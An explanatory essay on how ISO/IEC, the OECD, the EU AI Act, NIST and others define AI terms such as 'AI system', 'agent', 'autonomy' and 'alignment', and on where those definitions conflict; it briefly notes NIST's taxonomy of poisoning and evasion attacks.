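Standards bodies try to settle the meanings of technical terms before disputes reach court, by publishing definitions that engineers, companies and officials in different countries can share. The main international vocabulary for AI is ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national bodies such as Britain's BSI, published it in 2022.

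### How a committee writes a definition

ISO and IEC leave AI to a joint committee called SC 42. A new vocabulary goes through five steps:

1. The committee proposes a scope, and the national bodies vote on whether to start. ISO/IEC 22989 is meant for use in other standards and for "communications among diverse, interested parties or stakeholders".
2. A working group of experts writes a draft, often borrowing definitions from older standards.
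3. The national bodies comment, and the group revises the draft.
4. The national bodies vote. A draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. ISO and IEC publish the text and review it at least every five years.

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 passed nearly all its resolutions unanimously at an April 2024 meeting in Seoul (*Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024). But the United States objected to a second ballot on guidance for "lightweight AI systems", and the committee complained that another committee's plan for a standard on testing machine learning overlapped with work already under way. That October, Britain opposed a nine-month extension that moved publication of a taxonomy of AI methods to April 2027 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024).

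ISO's drafting rules require that a definition be able to replace its term in a sentence. ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI agent as an "automated entity that senses and responds to its environment" and acts to achieve its goals. If a bank's board orders staff to list every AI agent the bank uses, a list based on this definition would include a fraud detector that freezes suspicious accounts. It would arguably also include a thermostat, which senses the temperature and acts to reach a target. The definition suits a textbook, where "agent" has long had this broad sense, but the board probably wanted only language models that can send emails and move money.

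A standards committee can record a second meaning of a term in a note. ISO/IEC 22989 defines artificial general intelligence as AI that handles "a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance", which today's chatbots arguably do. A note adds that people often use the term in a stronger sense, for systems that can do every task a human can. A minister and a chief executive could both cite the standard and still disagree about whether artificial general intelligence exists.

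"Autonomy" is more likely to cause confusion, because the standard has no such note for it. ISO/IEC calls a system autonomous only if it is "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside control. A system that merely works without human intervention under specified conditions is *automated*. Recital 12 of the EU AI Act, however, describes autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement, which is close to what ISO/IEC calls automation. A warehouse robot that drives itself along fixed routes therefore has some autonomy under the Act but none under the standard. Its manufacturer could in good faith write "not autonomous" in the technical documentation and mislead the regulator.

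### The amendment on generative AI

ISO and IEC published the standard in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. SC 42 then began an amendment on generative AI. At the Seoul meeting it extended the timetable to 36 months, with publication due on 26 October 2026. National bodies voted on the text between August and November 2025, and the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's draft *Amendment 1: Generative AI* (2025) gives a publication date of 17 March 2027. If that date holds, the ISO/IEC vocabulary will gain entries for "large language model", "prompt" and "token" more than four years after ChatGPT's release. ISO/IEC registered a second amendment in October 2025, before the vote on the first closed.

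The draft defines an AI model as a "model used in an AI system", relying on the standard's existing definition of "model" as a physical, mathematical or other "logical representation" of something, such as a process or a set of data. This keeps the older textbook meaning of a model as a representation, which Sun and colleagues found a poor fit for networks that carry out tasks themselves. The draft is more helpful about what counts as part of a model, because it treats a prompt as an input to the system. Standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation would then fall outside the model, as Sun and colleagues also propose.

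The draft's treatment of alignment is weaker. It describes AI alignment as the effort to ensure that a system's use and outcomes "are aligned with the values and expectations of humans" and with human-centric objectives. "Safety alignment" is the part of this work that puts safeguards into the system and its use. The description of alignment is circular and doesn't specify which humans count. In the benefits office example, the auditor who checked for obedience could cite the managers' expectations, and the auditor who checked for unfairness could cite values and outcomes.

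The draft also describes alignment as work that people do, so it doesn't explain what it means to claim that a finished model "is aligned". SC 42 put the passage in the explanatory text on societal impact rather than in the list of defined terms, where the rule about replacing the term would have applied. The committee may have judged that no definition of alignment would pass a vote. If so, an explanatory paragraph was a reasonable compromise.

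### How the definition of "AI system" converged

Governments have had the most success defining "AI system". The OECD agreed on a definition in 2019 and revised it in 2023, and the EU then adopted nearly the same wording.

| Text | Objectives | How the system produces outputs | Outputs listed | Independence and change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined" | Not stated | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Varying levels of autonomy |
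| ISO/IEC 22989, 2022 | "Human-defined" | Not stated | Content, forecasts, recommendations, decisions | Varying levels of automation |
| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | "Infers, from the input it receives" | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Autonomy and adaptiveness both vary |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit" | "Infers, from the input it receives" | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Autonomy varies; the system "may" adapt |

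In 2023, the OECD made three important changes to its definition of AI. It added "content", which clearly covers chatbots and image generators. It introduced inference to help separate AI from software that only follows fixed instructions. It also dropped "human-defined" to recognize that systems can learn new objectives, as Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* explains.

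The EU had started with a different method. In 2021 the European Commission proposed to define AI as software built with any technique on a list, which included machine learning, systems of logical rules, and statistical methods. Officials could easily have checked software against the list, but "statistical methods" would have covered many ordinary programs, and the list would have needed updating whenever researchers invented a new technique. The Parliament and the member states preferred the OECD's approach.

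The text in *Article 3 Definitions* still differs from the OECD's in one respect. The OECD describes autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence about how AI systems vary. The EU moved both into the definition itself, so lawyers had to ask, as they had not with the OECD text, whether a system that never changes after its release could count as an AI system. It can, because the Act says only that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness".

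"Infers" caused more difficulty. A spreadsheet also takes an input and generates an output, and the Act does not specify what else a program must do to count as inferring. The definition began to apply on 2 February 2025. Four days later the European Commission approved draft guidelines on it, which it formally adopted on 29 July as the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025).

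The guidelines split the definition into seven elements and treat inference as the one that separates AI from simpler software. They exclude several kinds of program, such as basic data processing and simple prediction. A program that estimates a help desk's waiting time today from last month's average is not an AI system under the guidelines. Neither is a traditional chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions with a formula its programmers wrote. But the guidelines include early medical expert systems, which reason from rules that record doctors' knowledge. People wrote the decisive rules in both the chess and medical programs, so it is hard to distinguish them by the word "infers" alone.

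The exclusion that could have the largest effect concerns regression, which fits a formula to past data. The guidelines name linear and logistic regression in a passage on software that improves or speeds up traditional optimisation. They describe such models as able to infer, but classify them as only basic data processing.

Two lenders might score the same loan applicants, one with a logistic regression based on income and past debts and the other with a neural network. The second clearly has an AI system, and because credit scoring is a high-risk use, it will have to meet the duties for high-risk systems. The first could argue that the guidelines exempt its software, though a wrongful rejection would harm an applicant just as much. A regulator could answer that the exemption covers only regression used to speed up some other calculation, and the wording supports either reading.

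Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, says the guidelines leave plenty of grey area and raise more questions than they answer. It adds that this may not matter much in practice, because the Act's main duties apply to a few uses, most of which need technology sophisticated enough to be clearly AI. That is probably right for facial recognition. Credit scoring is an exception, because banks used regression for it long before they used neural networks.

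The Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system are not binding and are meant to change with experience, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition*, so the Commission can revise them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with final authority. Until it rules, the guidelines are useful mainly as evidence of how the Commission and national regulators are likely to read the definition.

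Even this successful case shows how little a shared definition can guarantee, since California's legislators attached almost the same wording to "artificial intelligence model".

### Other glossaries and taxonomies

The American standards agency NIST has tried two other methods. The first is a 2023 glossary, *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (AI 100-3), which lists other organisations' published definitions side by side, with their sources. Someone who looks up a word may find several meanings from different fields. This is a good way to discover that a term is overloaded, but a contract that said only "as defined by NIST" could leave a court with several definitions to choose from.

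NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2) is a taxonomy that classifies and names attacks on AI by what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and by the stage at which the attack takes place. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to fool a model that is already trained, for example by putting stickers on a stop sign. Engineers can agree on such terms fairly easily because each one corresponds to something an attacker does. NIST published the first full edition in January 2024 and a revised one in March 2025, which is much faster than SC 42's amendment. A small group of authors wrote it and did not need a vote of national bodies.

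The EU and the United States also produced a joint list of AI definitions through their Trade and Technology Council, a forum for officials from both sides. The first edition, from May 2023, had 65 terms, and a second followed in April 2024. Diplomats could use the list to avoid misunderstanding each other, but neither side changed its laws to match.

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have a committee on AI, JTC 21, whose work can have more legal effect. It has adopted ISO/IEC 22989 as a European standard, and CEN members voted on the standard's generative AI amendment at the same time as ISO members. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems.

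| Effort | Method | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Experts draft one definition for each concept and national bodies vote | Voluntary, unless a contract or law refers to it |
| NIST's glossary | Lists competing definitions with their sources | None |
| NIST's attack taxonomy | A small group of authors sorts attacks and names them | Voluntary |
| EU-US terminology | Officials from both sides agree on a list | None |
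| JTC 21's standards for the AI Act | A European committee drafts at the Commission's request | Presumption of compliance, once cited in the Official Journal |
| Commission guidelines | The Commission explains terms in the Act | Influential, but not binding on courts |

### The late European standards

JTC 21 missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025 for the AI Act standards. At the end of 2025 the Commission had cited none of them in the Official Journal, and the draft on quality management had only recently gone out for public comment. The delay was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus moved those duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to *The National Law Review*.

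A harmonised standard would help a company show that it meets a requirement such as accuracy or human oversight, but it could not override the Act's definitions of "provider" and "AI system". A committee that imports an ISO definition must therefore check it against the Act first. For example, ISO/IEC 22989 defines "performance" as a "measurable result", while under the Act performance depends on the system's intended purpose.

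The extra time gives JTC 21 a chance to resolve such conflicts. It also means companies that started preparing early have had to choose their own interpretations.

### Who defines the main disputed terms

Standards bodies have done less for the four words at the centre of most of the disputes.

| Term | Who defines it | Do the definitions agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | ISO/IEC 22989 treats it as a stage of the life cycle, after validation and before operation. California and New York define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. The EU Act defines "deployer" but not "deployment". | No |
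| Evaluation | ISO/IEC 22989 defines "evaluation data". The EU Act requires "model evaluation", and California's law makes an exception for some evaluations, but neither defines the word. | There is little to compare |
| Safety | ISO/IEC Guide 51 and EU product laws define it for products. Researchers define AI safety as a field. | Partly: the product definitions are close, but the research field is a different thing |
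| Alignment | The draft ISO amendment describes it. The EU Act uses it in two senses and defines neither. Researchers have several definitions. | No |

The entry for evaluation data shows how even a careful definition can be misunderstood. ISO/IEC treats the term as a synonym of test data, meaning "data used to assess the performance of a final model", and requires it to be separate from validation data, which developers use earlier to choose between versions. In ordinary English, though, "validation" sounds like the last check before approval. An official who reads that a model did well on its validation data may think it passed a final test, when its developers chose that version because it did well on that data.

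ISO is now working on standards for AI testing as well as for data. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) links testing techniques to the life-cycle stages in ISO/IEC 22989. In April 2026 Singapore proposed a further part, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI, according to InDiplomacy (2026). If the new part distinguishes typing prompts into a chatbot from attacking a company's network, buyers could ask which of the two a developer had paid for. Buyers would still need to ask because companies would not be obliged to use "red teaming" in ISO's sense.

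### Several definitions of "agent" at once

The term "agent" has become important faster than standards committees can work. The ISO definition dates from 2022, and at least three newer attempts to define it are under way.

The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, registered a project in July 2026 to define terms for AI agents in future networks. *Terms and definitions related to AI agents in future networks* (2026) explains that several of the ITU's own projects use inconsistent terms, and that the ambiguity hinders coordination between them. The ITU expects to finish in the third quarter of 2027. Four of the project's six supporting members are Chinese companies or research institutions, and the others are Japanese and South Korean, so the definitions may not match how American developers use the terms.

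California's SB 1106 adds a definition of "agentic artificial intelligence" to the state's Civil Code, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Part of the definition concerns whether a system can do more than respond to direct instructions, and whether it can send data out over a network or run commands on a computer. Technicians can check the last two capabilities. The bill's sponsor wanted a foundational definition to help state departments and legislators identify such systems.

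*Mind the Gap* (2026) surveys definitions of agentic systems from public bodies and companies, and finds technical errors in them. It then combines the documentation of six developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, into its own definition. Under this definition, an agentic system pursues goals by planning and carrying out actions in several steps, through tools or other agents, "with minimal human intervention once objectives are set".

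This excludes the thermostat, which doesn't plan. It may also exclude a coding assistant that can edit files and run programs but has to ask permission before every command. That assistant would still be an agent under ISO/IEC 22989, and its access to the computer would count towards the Californian definition. Each attempt to deal with the inconsistency has added another definition, though *Mind the Gap* also records the others.

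NIST began with the risks of autonomous AI agents, opening a consultation on their security in January 2026 (Simmons & Simmons, *AI View*, 2026). To respond, a company would still have needed some idea of what counts as an agent.

### Obstacles to using a standard

A published definition helps only people who can find it and have a reason to follow it. Price is a smaller obstacle for vocabulary than for other standards, since ISO shows its terms and definitions free on an online platform. The full documents usually have to be bought. One reseller's catalogue lists ISO/IEC 22989 at €76.23, and the German publisher of DIN's *Information technology* (2025) charges at least €74.80 for the draft amendment alone, though SC 42 supported a request to make the amendment freely available. A large company can easily afford these prices, but a journalist checking one word will probably use a search engine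 instead.

Standards are voluntary, so an ISO definition gains legal force only when a law copies it or refers to it. If a law copies the definition, ISO's later revisions don't apply. If California had copied ISO's definition of an AI agent in 2022, for example, an ISO amendment in 2027 would not change the state's law. Referring to the latest ISO version would keep the law up to date, but it would also let an unelected committee change what the law covers. Legislators therefore have good reasons to write their own definitions, even though each one gives the term another meaning.

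A company can solve part of this problem by specifying a definition in its own documents. If OpenAI or Google had stated in a safety framework that "deployment" included internal use, or had cited a published definition that did, others could have held the company to it without ISO's permission.

### The RAND and Irregular agenda

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) treats shared terminology as a project that deserves funding. The agenda, whose team came mainly from the research institute RAND and the company Irregular, combined the views of more than 20 experts on 68 possible projects. It ranks clarifying language through a standard taxonomy ninth among the most cost-effective projects.

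The researchers used this formula:

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

At a 14-person workshop, participants rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers converted the ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to reflect the description attached to each rating. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and the researchers searched public sources for existing work.

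Taxonomy had an average importance of 15.2, compared with 46.9 for the top project, a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI. It ranked well because the experts expected it to be fairly easy. It was tenth in the underlying scores but higher in the published list, which leaves out auditing protocols. Those had the second-highest score and appear in a separate list of the most important projects.

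The ranking is sensitive to single ratings because a 5 counts for ten times as much as a 4. The published average and spread for taxonomy match a panel of ten in which one person gave it a 5, five gave it a 4, two gave it a 3 and two gave it a 2. If the person who gave it a 5 had given it a 4, its average importance would have dropped from 15.2 to 6.2 and its cost-effectiveness from 0.51 to about 0.21, and it would have left the top ten. The result shows that informed people consider the work useful and cheap, but it is weak evidence that terminology should be funded ahead of the projects ranked just below it.

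Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular sells red teaming, evaluation and auditing, and could profit if others adopt the agenda. One contributor also co-founded a company that makes tools for monitoring agents. RAND gave the full disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias in the method and the recommendations. The conflict matters most for the proposals on red-teaming specifications, auditing and security standards, which the disclosure links to Irregular's business. The disclosure does not link the taxonomy to any product.

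The agenda's proposals for terminology include:

- a "living glossary", which editors would keep updating and which would explain common confusions and show where several meanings coexist;
- large surveys of how researchers, policymakers and companies use important terms;
- a search for ambiguous words in existing and proposed laws;
- tests of whether new definitions improve people's understanding.

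The tests may be the most valuable of these, because committees normally ask whether experts accept a definition without checking whether anyone else understands it. Researchers could give a glossary entry to half of a group of legislative staff, then show everyone the sentence "the model was evaluated before deployment" and ask whether employees might already have been using the model. If the staff who saw the entry did no better than the others, it would need rewriting, even if national bodies had voted for it.

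Gekker and colleagues also warn against standardising too early, which can suppress useful differences in how people think about a problem. They want glossaries to distinguish confusion that a definition can clear up from disagreements about assumptions or goals, and to document those disagreements openly. A glossary could show Ruth and Omar that they mean different things by "AI safety", but its editors should not choose between the two meanings.

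The history of the term "AI system" supports the warning. In 2019 the OECD wrote that people define a system's objectives, which seemed safe at the time, but it removed the phrase four years later. ISO/IEC 22989 still contains the phrase, and the draft amendment keeps it.
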